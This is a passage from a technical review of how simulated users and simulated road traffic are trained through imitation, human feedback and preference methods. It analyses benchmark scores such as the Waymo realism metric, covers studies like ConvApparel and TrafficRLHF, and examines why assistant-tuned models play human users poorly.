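They scored the results with Montali and colleagues' likelihood-based test, in which higher is better. On 880 scenes, the original model scored 0.7581. Further ordinary imitation raised this to 0.7590, while the same amount of CAT-K training raised it to 0.7616. On the public leaderboard, a fine-tuned model with 7 million parameters scored 0.7702, ahead of one with 102 million at 0.7614. Closed-loop training probably doesn't explain the whole lead, since an ordinarily trained 7-million-parameter model reached 0.7671 after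 a long search for better settings.

### One recording of many possible futures

The rollouts had to stay close to the recording during fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues let the model sample from its five most likely movements according to their probability, without steering it towards the recorded path, the score fell to 0.6478. If the recorded car turned left at a junction and the simulated car goes straight on, the recording no longer shows how to drive well from there. Training then pulls the simulated car towards a road it did not take.

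The same thing can happen in conversation. Suppose the kettle customer who wrote "dont have it. its the blue one" later told the chatbot that they bought it in March. A simulated customer who had just said "not sure, got it like 2 weeks ago" would contradict itself if it then gave the recorded answer. Ordinary imitation avoids this because it always pairs the recorded answer with the recorded conversation. The problem appears when developers train on the simulator's own conversations but still use the recorded answers as targets.

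CAT-K avoids bad targets by staying near the recording, so the model gets little practice in other plausible futures. *Learning Rollout from Sampling* (2026) criticises this limit on exploration. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) instead lets the model drift freely but still trains it against the original recorded future. This approach gives the model more practice at recovering from mistakes, but depends even more on the recorded future being a sensible goal.

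The standard realism score has a related weakness, because it compares the simulated runs with a single recorded future. Hwang, Om and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flow-ERD* that it gives no credit for plausible behaviour that is not in the recording. They therefore also measured how far apart each road user's end positions were across repeated simulations of the same scene. In their tests, fine-tuning SMART with CAT-K raised its realism score from 0.7807 to 0.7842 but cut this measure of diversity by 10%, from 0.1655 to 0.1491. Three other fine-tuning methods also reduced diversity, and an adversarial method caused the largest drop, to 0.1420.

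Hwang and colleagues fine-tune their own traffic model on its rollouts, using an objective that pulls the rollouts towards the distribution learned from recordings and adds a small bonus for variety. Realism rose from 0.7836 to 0.7869, while diversity fell only from 0.1858 to 0.1828. Without the bonus, diversity fell to 0.1684. In one scene where SMART drove straight on in almost every run, the version with the bonus also made occasional U-turns.

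However, more varied behaviour isn't necessarily more human. Each scene has only one recorded future, so nobody knows how much real drivers would have varied in it. The bonus also makes the training target slightly flatter than the human distribution, so a simulator that matched the target perfectly would produce rare behaviour too often.

### Too few demonstrations

Ordinary imitation can also put too much weight on one recorded reply. If a situation $x$ occurs only once in the training data, the simulator maximises the likelihood by giving the recorded reply a probability of 1, even if many other replies were possible. This normally doesn't happen because the model uses the same parameters for similar situations, so it also learns from other people's replies. Developers can also reduce the problem by stopping training early. With a small dataset, the model has few similar situations to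 learn from and may repeat a handful of replies.

Rare behaviour may be missing from a small dataset. If 1% of customers threaten to leave a bad review, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 100 conversations contains no such threat.

Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, fine-tuned a simulator on WildChat without telling it anything about the user. Its conversations lasted 3.55 turns on average, compared with 4.31 for people, and it refined its requests step by step 32.3% of the time, compared with 48.4%. This looks like narrowing, but a shortage of data can hardly be the main cause, because WildChat is large.

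In another test, a language model judge rated how well simulated users matched a description of their personality and goal. Tennenholtz and colleagues used the entropy of these ratings to measure behavioural diversity. The entropy was 1.04 for real users, 0.73 for a model that was only prompted, and between 1.28 and 1.64 for simulators fine-tuned with such descriptions. By this measure, the fine-tuned simulators varied more than real users. The case against small datasets therefore depends more on the mathematics of the objective than on these experiments.

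### Mistaking an effect for a cause

An imitation-trained model learns which circumstances tend to accompany an action, and these may not be its causes. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Their example is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model whose input includes the dashboard can use the light to predict braking in the recordings very well. On the road, it brakes too late or not at all, because the light comes on only after it has braked.

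The labels that developers use to control simulated users can introduce a similar confusion. Tennenholtz and colleagues describe a common procedure in which a language model reads a complete conversation and summarises the user, for example as "easily frustrated". The simulator then learns to write that user's messages given the label. But if the user became frustrated because the support agent gave useless answers, the label is partly an effect of that agent's behaviour. A tester who asks for a frustrated user will then get one even when a new agent does everything right.

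Suppose a shopping agent can recommend item A, which 80% of users buy, or item B, which 20% buy. The old agent recommended each half the time, so half of the logged conversations are labelled "made a purchase". If a new agent always recommends item A, real users will buy 80% of the time, but a simulator that draws labels at the logged rate and then acts them out will still buy only 50% of the time, so the improvement won't appear in the simulated results.

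To test this, Tennenholtz and colleagues fine-tuned simulators on conversations with nine shoe-shopping agents and then had them talk to four others, including a very terse one. Real customers of the terse agent wrote 11.7 words per turn and expressed negative sentiment 11.9% of the time. A simulator with labels from complete conversations wrote 25.4 words per turn and was negative 26.8% of the time. The variance of its total word count also grew faster than the human variance, from 1.76 times as large in conversations of two turns to 7.19 times in those of six or more.

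The proposed remedy still uses only demonstrations. A language model labels the user's mood and intentions at each turn, using only the conversation so far, and the simulator learns to generate these labels before writing each message. With the terse agent, this simulator wrote 14.1 words per turn and was negative 18.2% of the time. When it could also read the agent's instructions, the figures were 11.8 words and 12.2%, almost the same as for people.

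This gives testers less control. They can no longer insist that a customer become frustrated, though Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest specifying an impatient customer and seeing whether frustration follows. Their results don't fully support their claim that turn-by-turn labels resolve the distortions on WildChat. With the labels, the simulator made highly detailed requests 21.1% of the time, compared with 11.5% for people, and refined its requests even less often than the simulator without labels.

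### ConvApparel: customers meet an unhelpful agent

A simulator is most useful for testing agents that don't exist yet, so it has to react sensibly to behaviour it has never seen. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) built a dataset at Google to test this. They paid 897 people to shop for clothes and shoes by chatting with an AI system, and collected 4,146 conversations. About 80% of the tasks went to a helpful agent. The rest went to an agent with a worse search engine and instructions to misread keywords subtly, dwell on the least important request and insert fun facts. For example, it told a shopper who wanted black heels for a wedding that brides in some cultures wear black shoes.

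After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at each turn. They reported frustration at a higher rate with the unhelpful agent than with the helpful one (0.16 versus 0.06) and satisfaction at a lower rate (0.23 versus 0.38). They also accepted fewer recommendations from the unhelpful agent, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Meshi and colleagues compared three simulators built on Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, which included a reminder that real users are usually brief. The second also received the three most similar human conversations at every turn, a technique called in-context learning. The third was trained on the human conversations through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each simulator had 300 conversations with each agent.

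The first test compares simulated and human conversations on 11 measures, such as length and the number of recommendations rejected. For each measure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic gives the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With the helpful agent, the SFT simulator was closer to people than the prompted one on 8 of the 11 measures, and the in-context simulator was closer on 9. Both were still far from matching people. For the number of turns, the gap was 0.622 for SFT and 0.343 for in-context learning, compared with 0.033 between two random groups of human conversations.

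For the human-likeness test, Meshi and colleagues trained a discriminator on human and simulated conversations. It was right 99% of the time and gave all three simulators an average probability of 0.004 of being human. Even a simple classifier that used only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. Meshi and Goldman's *ConvApparel* (2026), a blog post about the study, mentions flawless grammar and overly predictable turn-taking as signs that gave away even the best SFT simulators.

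A further experiment shows a difference between the simulators that these scores do not. A discriminator trained only on the prompted simulator's conversations classified nearly all SFT conversations as human, with an average score of 0.963. One trained on SFT conversations still recognised the prompted ones, with 98% accuracy overall. Fine-tuning had evidently removed the more obvious faults and left subtler ones.

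For the counterfactual test, Meshi and colleagues gave the in-context and SFT simulators only conversations with the helpful agent and then had them talk to the unhelpful one. Both became more frustrated, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The prompted simulator mostly stayed polite and patient. The table shows how far the simulators were from people who talked to the unhelpful agent on six of the measures. Its last column adds an SFT simulator trained on the full dataset.

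| Measure | Prompted | In-context, helpful agent only | SFT, helpful agent only | SFT, both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 | 0.673 |
| User's words | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 | 0.217 |
| Turns with a question | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.055 | 0.082 |
| Preferences stated | 0.838 | 0.500 | 0.243 | 0.443 |
| Recommendations accepted | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.075 |
| Greetings and thanks | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.157 |

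In-context learning beat prompting on 10 of the 11 measures, and SFT beat it on 9. According to the paper's text, in-context learning generalised better than SFT, with a smaller gap on 8 measures, but in its table SFT has the smaller gap on 8. On 8 measures, with 2 ties, the SFT simulator that had never seen the unhelpful agent matched that agent's real customers better than the one whose training data included them. The paper doesn't discuss this result. More relevant data shouldn't make a simulator worse, so differences between the trained simulators may be due in good part to chance or to details of training. The advantage over prompting is larger and more consistent.

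Meshi and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction, from the unhelpful agent to the helpful one. They had too few conversations with the unhelpful agent for SFT, so they tried only in-context learning, which beat prompting on 9 of 11 measures.

These results differ from the failures that Tennenholtz and colleagues found when simulators were paired with new agents, probably because the ConvApparel simulators worked only from the conversation so far and had no label that revealed how it would end. ConvApparel also tests only one kind of bad agent, so it can't show how the simulators would respond to others, such as repetitive or far too formal ones.

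### Right actions, wrong patterns

Small errors can also accumulate even if the simulator never enters an unfamiliar situation. Suppose people playing a game repeat their previous choice 40% of the time, and a simulator does so 50% of the time. No single choice looks wrong, but the difference becomes clear over a long enough session.

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, looked for patterns of this kind in 30 short psychological tasks. They compared 97 people with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 tasks, the models' results were statistically indistinguishable from people's. A classifier given only those results had an average AUC of 0.55, little better than chance. (AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random human above a random machine.) With measures of how each participant worked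 through the task, the AUC was 0.88.

Rmus and colleagues then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning open models on three tasks that they could present as text. In one of these, the Iowa Gambling Task, players repeatedly draw from four decks of cards with different risks and rewards. The behavioural patterns of interest include how often a player stays with a deck after a win and how often they switch after a loss. The researchers measured how far the models were from people in standard deviations, averaged over such patterns.

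The three commercial models were between 1.07 and 1.65 standard deviations from people. Fine-tuning on individual human actions (ordinary imitation) brought the average distance down to 0.40. That was close to the 0.44 of Centaur, which other researchers had trained on more than 10 million human decisions from over 160 experiments.

Rmus and colleagues got the distance down to 0.22 by adding the patterns themselves to the training objective:

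$$L = L_{\text{actions}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k \left(\frac{f_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{actions}}$ is the usual imitation loss, $f_k$ is the simulator's value for pattern $k$ over a whole session, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that value among people. The weights $\lambda$ and $w_k$ set how much each part counts. This is still imitation, because all the targets come from human data, but it now covers whole sessions as well as single actions. But the added term rewards only a match with the human average, so a simulator that made every player average would satisfy it. The distances of 0.40 and 0.22 also compare averages.

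The improvement was mostly limited to the patterns and tasks used in training. A classifier labelled 66% of the simulator's sessions as human after training on patterns, compared with 42% after training on actions alone. When the classifier used patterns that Rmus and colleagues had left out of training, the figures fell to 39% and 34%. On a different task they were 20% and 17%, and the distances from human behaviour rose to 0.66 and 0.62, so training on patterns did slightly worse by that measure. A developer using this method therefore has to know in advance which patterns matter in each task. The classifier labelled 44% of Centaur's sessions as human, although Centaur was not trained on the patterns. This suggests that broad human data can provide part of the benefit, but Centaur's training may have included similar tasks.

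## Can human judgements of realism correct simulated drivers and embodied agents?

Rmus and colleagues had to choose in advance which patterns to correct. A person watching a simulated driver doesn't need such a list, because anyone who drives will notice a car that leaves the road for no reason. Human judgement is therefore an obvious way to correct the faults that imitation leaves behind, including compounding errors. Researchers have tried it on characters in a virtual house and on simulated traffic, though some more recent traffic work replaces the human judges with a formula that compares each simulation with a recording.

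### Feedback in the Playhouse

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained characters that see, move and speak in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house full of furniture and toys. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, carries out the instructions or answers the questions.

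The researchers first trained a solver to imitate recordings of two people playing together. People then gave it instructions, and raters watched videos of the results. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf, a rater might mark the moment the solver picked up the duck as progress and the moment it wandered into the wrong room as a mistake. Raters made an average of 14 marks per five-minute episode, and over 5.1 million in total.

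Abramson and colleagues didn't ask raters to compare whole episodes, because two free-form episodes are usually too different to compare. They compared moments within a single episode instead. If a rater made only positive marks between times $t_1$ and $t_2$, the reward model learns to prefer the later moment by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(U(t_2) - U(t_1)\big)$$

where $U(t)$ is its estimate of how well the episode has gone up to time $t$. Negative marks reverse the order. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with moments in place of replies, and the solver's reward at each step is the change in $U$.

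The researchers then trained the solver on this reward while it continued to imitate the human recordings. Training with live setters was impractical, so they replayed recordings of setters, which couldn't answer the solver's questions. They also tried simulated setters trained by imitation to give instructions. Solvers trained with simulated setters did as well with live people as those trained with recordings, but worse on a set of deliberately difficult scenarios.

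In live tests, setters judged the solver trained on feedback successful 89% of the time, or 93% as often as human solvers. *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) reports that the imitation-trained solver succeeded just over 70% of the time in an earlier test, or 75% as often as people. These figures come from separate tests, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the solver trained on feedback also did significantly better in a direct comparison. More imitation would probably not have achieved this. On a task of putting one object next to another, the solver stopped improving after about 700,000 rounds of imitation, and feedback then roughly doubled its success rate.

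DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports two rounds of feedback and training on one task, building towers. Agents succeeded 28% of the time with imitation alone, 57% after the first round and 72% after the second. People succeeded 61% of the time.

Outperforming people suited the project's aim, which was to build a capable helper. DeepMind even lists it as a weakness that imitation-trained characters don't reliably take shortcuts or show more dexterity than an average player. But a simulated human player should fail about as often as people do. The solver came closest to this after one round, when its success rate was 4 percentage points below theirs. After the second round, it was 11 points above. The raters had marked progress towards a goal, so their marks could make the solver more humanlike only while people were better at the task than it was.

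### TrafficRLHF: choosing the most realistic of five scenes

Cao and colleagues asked their judges about realism directly. Their method, TrafficRLHF, started with 500 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of 5.5 hours of recorded driving in two cities. For each scene, a traffic model called CTG generated five continuations. CTG is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into plausible paths in many small steps. A tester can steer those steps towards a goal, which here was to avoid collisions.

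The labellers, who needed only driving experience, watched videos of the five versions and picked the most realistic. Each pick gave four comparisons, with the chosen version as the winner over each of the others. If they rejected all five, the recorded scene was the winner instead.

Cao and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict these choices with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, using 400 of the labelled examples for training and 100 for testing. Its accuracy levelled off quickly, and with more examples it began to vary more between runs. They took this as a possible sign of overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere, so they used a reward model trained on only 200 examples.

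In the last step, they fine-tuned the traffic model on its original training objective plus the reward model's score, weighted by $\alpha$ (0.1 for CTG). The original objective plays a similar role to the KL penalty, but it pulls the simulator towards the recordings rather than towards its behaviour before fine-tuning.

Cao and colleagues tested the result on 100 other scenes, each simulated for 10 seconds. The failure rate is the average share of vehicles in a scene that crash or leave the road. The realism deviation measures how far the distributions of acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) are from those in the recordings. Lower values are better on both measures. The table shows CTG's results when the researchers steered it towards five different goals.

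| Goal given to CTG | Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Realism deviation before | Realism deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 0.271 | 0.054 | 0.569 | 0.376 |
| Stay on the road | 0.455 | 0.214 | 0.501 | 0.392 |
| Reach a waypoint | 0.387 | 0.341 | 0.564 | 0.734 |
| Drive at a target speed | 0.179 | 0.156 | 0.855 | 0.732 |
| Keep to a speed limit | 0.165 | 0.152 | 0.359 | 0.361 |

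Failures fell most, by 80%, under the same goal that CTG had when it generated the scenes for the labellers. When the vehicles had a waypoint to reach, they failed slightly less often, but their movements became 30% less like real ones. Cao and colleagues suggest that steering the model towards the waypoint may have overpowered what it had learned from the reward.

The same reward model helped two other traffic models less, reducing failures from 0.314 to 0.23 for BITS and from 0.39 to 0.22 for TrafficGen. Cao and colleagues had fine-tuned only parts of these models, and the labellers had seen only CTG's scenes. When labellers judged scenes from the model being fine-tuned, failures fell a little further, to 0.21 for BITS and 0.18 for TrafficGen. Abramson and colleagues likewise argue that developers need new ratings as the simulator changes. They collected a second round for the towers, whereas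 Cao and colleagues left repeated rounds to future work.

Cao and colleagues do not report asking people to judge the fine-tuned traffic. They measure human preference with a score computed by the reward model, where lower is better, and it fell from 13.21 to 3.7 for CTG. Training optimised the reward model's output, so this score would probably have improved even if people didn't find the traffic more realistic. The failure rate and the realism deviation are better evidence because they don't depend on the reward model. However, a computer can detect crashes and departures from the road without human labels, and the paper doesn't compare its method with fine-tuning on a simple penalty for them. The experiment therefore shows that a few hundred human choices can remove many gross errors from a weak simulator, but not that people find the result more realistic or that human judges were necessary.

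### How the Waymo realism score works

Later methods report their results on the benchmark by Montali and colleagues, which involves no human judges. As *UniMM* (2025) lists them, the realism score covers nine features in three groups:

- **Movement:** speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration.
- **Interaction:** distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision.
- **Map:** distance to the road edge and driving off the road.

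The 2025 version added running red lights.

*SceneDiffuser* (2024) gives the details of the histograms. With 32 runs of 80 time steps each, every road user has 2,560 simulated values for its speed, for example, and the recorded speed at each moment gets the probability of the bin it falls into. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write the score for a scene as

$$\sum_d w_d \left[\prod_{(a,t)} \hat{P}_{d,a}\big(k^*_{d,a,t}\big)\right]^{1/|V|}$$

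where $k^*_{d,a,t}$ is the bin that contains the recorded value of feature $d$ for road user $a$ at time $t$, $\hat{P}_{d,a}$ is the simulated histogram, $|V|$ is the number of combinations of road user and time step, and $w_d$ is the weight of the feature. The bracket is a geometric mean of probabilities. The final score is an ordinary average over scenes.

*BehaviorGPT* (2024) reports a score of 0.3985 for straight-line extrapolation, which continues each road user's current motion. The best models now score nearly 0.79. Scores from different papers may not be comparable, since the benchmark's weights have changed. BehaviorGPT, for example, scores 0.747 in one table and 0.7637 in another.

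A simulator that matches the real distribution perfectly doesn't always get the highest score. Suppose 70% of drivers stop at an amber light and 30% drive through, and that, to keep the example simple, the two groups never share a speed bin. If a simulator stops with probability $q$, its average score for speed is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$$

A simulator that stops 70% of the time, as people do, scores 0.58, while one that always stops scores 0.70. The formula is linear in the simulator's probabilities, so it has the same weakness as a fixed judge. If the benchmark averaged the logarithms of the probabilities over scenes, as maximum likelihood does, stopping 70% of the time would score highest.

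The effect is probably weaker in practice, because speeds change during a run and the two groups would share many bins. The geometric mean also rewards a simulator for covering all the values that occur in a scene. Still, this bias towards typical behaviour may help explain why Hwang and colleagues found that several fine-tuning methods raised realism scores while reducing diversity.

### Ranking simulations by their distance from a recording

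Human judges are slow when a scene contains many road users. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback*, had five people rank 500 pairs of simulated scenes by realism. A ranking took an average of 0.7 seconds for scenes with one road user and 42.1 seconds for scenes with 80. They estimate that labelling their whole training set would have taken one person 633 days.

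They therefore used the recordings to choose the preferred runs. For each training scene, their traffic model produced 64 runs, and a formula ranked them by their distance from the recorded events. The 16 closest runs counted as winners and the 16 farthest as losers. They then trained the model on pairs of winners and losers, using a loss much like DPO's.

The distance depends on five features of each road user at each moment: whether it is in a collision, how far it is from the road boundary, how close it is to others, how hard it is accelerating or braking, and its speed. For each road user, the distance is

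$$\min_{\mu} \sum_{t,t'} \mu_{t,t'}\; c\big(\phi_t, \phi^*_{t'}\big)$$

where $\phi_t$ is the list of features at simulated moment $t$, $\phi^*_{t'}$ is the list at recorded moment $t'$, and $c$ measures how different they are. The numbers $\mu_{t,t'}$ pair simulated moments with recorded ones, and the formula uses the pairing that makes the total difference smallest. This method, optimal transport, doesn't penalise a car for braking a second later than the recorded driver did, as long as it brakes in the same way.

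The features don't include position either, so a safe right turn can count as close to a recorded left turn. That may be why this distance worked better than the average gap in metres between the simulated and recorded paths. Tian and Goel's starting model had a realism score of 0.721. Training on their rankings raised it to 0.739, while training on rankings by that gap lowered it to 0.714. Most of the gain came from the score for keeping to the map, which rose from 0.815 to 0.867.

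When Tian and Goel trained the model only to imitate the 32 best runs of each scene, the score reached just 0.723, because this raised the probability of bad runs along with good ones. The gain depended on also showing the model worse runs for comparison.

They also tried a common shortcut that treats the recorded scene as the winner and every simulated run as a loser, which scored 0.720. The model had already learned to give recordings a much higher probability than its own runs, so it could satisfy these comparisons without learning which of its own runs were better. Tian and Goel found another danger in this approach in a separate experiment, where they trained a network to distinguish recorded from simulated driving. The network was right 83% of the time, but it relied heavily on how smooth the paths were. It gave a simulation with zigzag paths but otherwise human-like behaviour only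 a 19% chance of being preferred, and gave a smooth one in which vehicles got stuck on the road an 88% chance.

More comparisons also made training safer. With an average of only half a comparison per scene, the model moved away from its starting point and its score fell below 0.721. Tian and Goel attribute this to over-optimising an incomplete signal. With more comparisons, moving the same distance produced a better score, but moving too far eventually lowered it again. This is a reason to be cautious about methods that rely on a few hundred human labels, although Cao and colleagues used a different training algorithm.

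Tian and Goel compared their distance with the Waymo score and found that runs closer to the recording tended to score higher. Some agreement was likely because both measures use similar features. They acknowledge that their distance doesn't always follow human preference. They also timed people ranking scenes, but they don't report how often those people's rankings agreed with the distance.

### Using the realism score as the reward

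Ahmadi and colleagues go a step further and use the Waymo score itself as the reward. They started from SMART, the traffic model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned with CAT-K. The difficulty is that the score belongs to a set of runs, while reinforcement learning works better with a separate reward for each run. Their solution is to remove each run in turn and see how the score of the remaining runs changes:

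$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_{-j} - S_{-i}$$

Here $S_{-i}$ is the score of the set without run $i$. A run gets a positive reward if removing it lowers the score.

Suppose the recorded driver drove through the amber light, and one of four simulated runs does too. For simplicity, let the score be the share of runs that match the recording. The score is 0 if the matching run is removed and 1/3 if any one of the others is removed. The average of these four scores is 0.25. Each run's reward is that average minus the score without the run, so the matching run gets 0.25 and each of the others gets about −0.08.

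Ahmadi and colleagues used four runs per scene and set a target KL divergence of only 0.01 nats from the starting model. On the benchmark's private test set, the score rose from 0.7824 to 0.7867, slightly above the 0.7856 of a SMART model fine-tuned with CAT-K. The table compares different training signals in the two studies. Its figures for Ahmadi and colleagues come from a different set of scenes, where their model started at 0.7804.

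| Training signal | Study | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path distance from the recording | Tian and Goel | 0.721 | 0.714 |
| Same collisions as in the recording | Tian and Goel | 0.721 | 0.724 |
| All five features | Tian and Goel | 0.721 | 0.739 |
| Path distance from the recording | Ahmadi and colleagues | 0.7804 | 0.7801 |
| Penalty for collisions and leaving the road | Ahmadi and colleagues | 0.7804 | 0.7786 |
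| The Waymo score | Ahmadi and colleagues | 0.7804 | 0.7830 |

Distance from the recorded path failed as a guide to realism in both studies. Ahmadi and colleagues give the example of a simulated car in a dangerous situation, where suddenly returning to the recorded path may be the least realistic move.

They also had more success with destinations than Cao and colleagues did with waypoints. They gave road users their recorded end positions as goals and rewarded both realism and reaching the goal. The share of road users that missed their goal fell from 16.6% to 9.2%, while the realism score hardly changed, from 0.7830 to 0.7819. This may be because their model learned to pursue goals and drive realistically at the same time, whereas CTG's steering is applied while a scene is being generated and can work against what the model has learned. However, the two studies also used different models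 and data.

The improvement in the Waymo score is larger than chance would explain, since the standard error is about 0.0003. But the model was trained on this score, so it should do well on it. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that the score is only a proxy for realism, and that its limitations may partly explain the small differences between the best models.

### Are these still preferences?

Tian and Goel describe the preferences in their data as implicit in the demonstrations. No human or automated judge compares two runs to decide which is more realistic. The information about human behaviour comes from the same recordings as in ordinary imitation, so in that respect these methods are imitation measured over whole runs. Unlike ordinary imitation, they also let the simulator learn from situations that its own actions lead to.

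These measures still involve a preference, but it is the developer's. Tian and Goel's distance gives collisions a weight of 10, distance from the road boundary 5, closeness to others 2, and speed and effort 1 each. The Waymo score also uses weights. In setting them, developers decide that a crash matters more than a small difference in speed, whereas the likelihood objective has no way to tell important errors from unimportant ones. The choice matters a great deal, since the score fell to 0.705 when Tian and Goel ranked runs only by comfort, which favours the right amount of acceleration and braking.

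Turning recordings into comparisons also changes what the simulator aims at. Return to the amber light, and suppose imitation has worked perfectly, so that the simulator stops 70% of the time. When the recorded driver stopped, simulated runs that stop are closer to the recording and win. When the recorded driver drove through, the other runs win. Over many similar scenes, stopping therefore wins 70% of its comparisons with driving through. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a difference in reward of $\log(0.7/0.3)$. At the optimum of DPO, the odds of stopping become

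$$\frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, these odds are 5.4 to 1, so the simulator now stops 84% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ would raise that share further. The starting model already reflected the fact that most drivers stop, and training on the comparisons counts that fact a second time.

Adversarial training uses the same recordings but in theory avoids this problem, because its discriminator is retrained against the simulator. Tian and Goel did not use it because it is unstable and takes a lot of compute. Their method is simpler, but it can make a simulator's behaviour less varied than that of the people it learned from.

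### What happens to real crashes?

Labellers who reject every simulated crash will usually be right. Suppose real drivers crash in one scene in 10,000 and a poor simulator crashes in one in ten. In an equal mixture of real and simulated scenes, a crash is then 1,000 times as likely to be simulated as real. Once training lowers the simulator's crash rate to the real one, a crash is equally likely to be either. If training continues until the simulator crashes once in a million scenes, a crash is 100 times as likely to be real. The reward model was trained on the labellers' original verdicts, so it continues to penalise crashes even when the simulator has too few.

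The strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, determines where this process stops. If a crash has a reward of −1 and everything else has a reward of 0, the optimum matches the real crash rate when $\beta$ is about 0.14. The simulator still crashes in about one scene in 70 when $\beta = 0.5$, but in only about one in 200,000 when $\beta = 0.1$, which is a twentieth of the real rate. A developer could choose $\beta$ to match accident statistics, but those statistics would have to come from a source other than the labels.

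No experiment discussed here tests this directly. Cao and colleagues count every collision as a failure and give no real-world collision rate for comparison. In their method, labellers never reject a recorded crash, because a recorded scene can only be the preferred option in a comparison. But 5.5 hours of ordinary driving is unlikely to contain many crashes, so this rule offers little protection.

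Tian and Goel's distance ranks simulated runs with a crash higher if the recorded scene contains a similar one, rather than always favouring runs that avoid collisions. But recorded crashes are so rare that simulated runs with crashes would lose nearly all comparisons across similar scenes, and their rarity would count twice in the simulator, as it did for drivers who go through amber lights.

The Waymo score would hardly reveal the loss. If real drivers crash in one scene in 10,000 and nobody can tell in advance which one, a simulator that never crashes gives the recorded outcome a probability of 1 in all the other scenes. It would average 0.9999 on the collision feature, slightly higher than the 0.9998 for a simulator with exactly the right crash rate.

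Some evidence suggests that crash penalties stop being useful as simulators improve. In the comparison above, attention to collisions slightly raised the score of Tian and Goel's weaker model, while a penalty for collisions and leaving the road lowered the score of Ahmadi and colleagues' stronger one. The two signals differed, and most of the decline came from the map features, so the difference in results may have other causes. But Montali and colleagues had already warned against judging realism by collision rates, since simulated cars that never move can bring the rate to zero.

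A tester who needs rare events can add them deliberately. *ECoSim* (2026), for example, generates unusual scenes by copying behaviour from one road user to another in a similar situation. Such scenes can show how a self-driving car reacts to a dangerous driver. To estimate how often the car would crash on real roads, the tester still needs to know how common such drivers are, and a simulator that has learned to avoid crashes can't provide that number.

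## Why does preference training for helpfulness make a model worse at playing people?

In the traffic experiments, labellers judged simulated drivers on their driving. Most simulated users, by contrast, come from models trained as assistants. A developer describes a customer in the prompt and tells a model such as GPT-4o to write that customer's messages. During the model's training, people or language models compared answers to users' requests and favoured those that were complete, polite and consistent. Real users are often terse or vague, and sometimes hostile.

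A prompt doesn't undo that training, because it changes the situation $x$ but not the parameters $\theta$. If the judges marked down curt answers, the reweighting made curtness less probable, and a request for a curt customer has to overcome that lower probability. But the judges never saw the model play a customer, so only experiments can show how far the effect extends to such roles.

Kang and colleagues describe what they think is lost with a formula for what they call a persona mixture model:

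$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)\, dz$$

Here $z$ stands for everything about the speaker that the conversation doesn't state, such as personality, mood and goals. A base model learned from text by many writers. In effect, it picks a speaker who fits the conversation so far and writes what that speaker would say. Kang and colleagues argue that assistant training makes the personality part of $z$ almost independent of $x$, so the model uses the same helpful voice in every conversation.

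### GPT-4o in the role of the user

Naous and colleagues prompted several assistants to play users, telling them to write short messages, make occasional typos and spread requests over several turns. The table compares GPT-4o with UserLM-8b, the larger of the two models they trained on the user's half of real chats.

| Measure | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
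| Word overlap with the description of the user's aim | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Probability of being human, according to an AI-text detector | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1 score) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Sticking to the original request | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

In the role test, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. Someone who needed the answer wouldn't have it, but GPT-4o, playing the user, supplied one about 61% of the time. In the last test, the assistant suggests talking about something else, and GPT-4o often went along with it.

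The safer conclusion from Naous and colleagues' results is that a better assistant isn't reliably a better simulator. They conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, but their evidence for this is mixed. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role less often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which did so 80.2% of the time. Among Meta's Llama assistants, the 8-billion-parameter model predicted WildChat users' messages less well than the 1-billion-parameter one (perplexity of 21.40 versus 16.08). But in each family, the larger model did better on three of the six measures in the paper's table, though the paper's text counts fewer.

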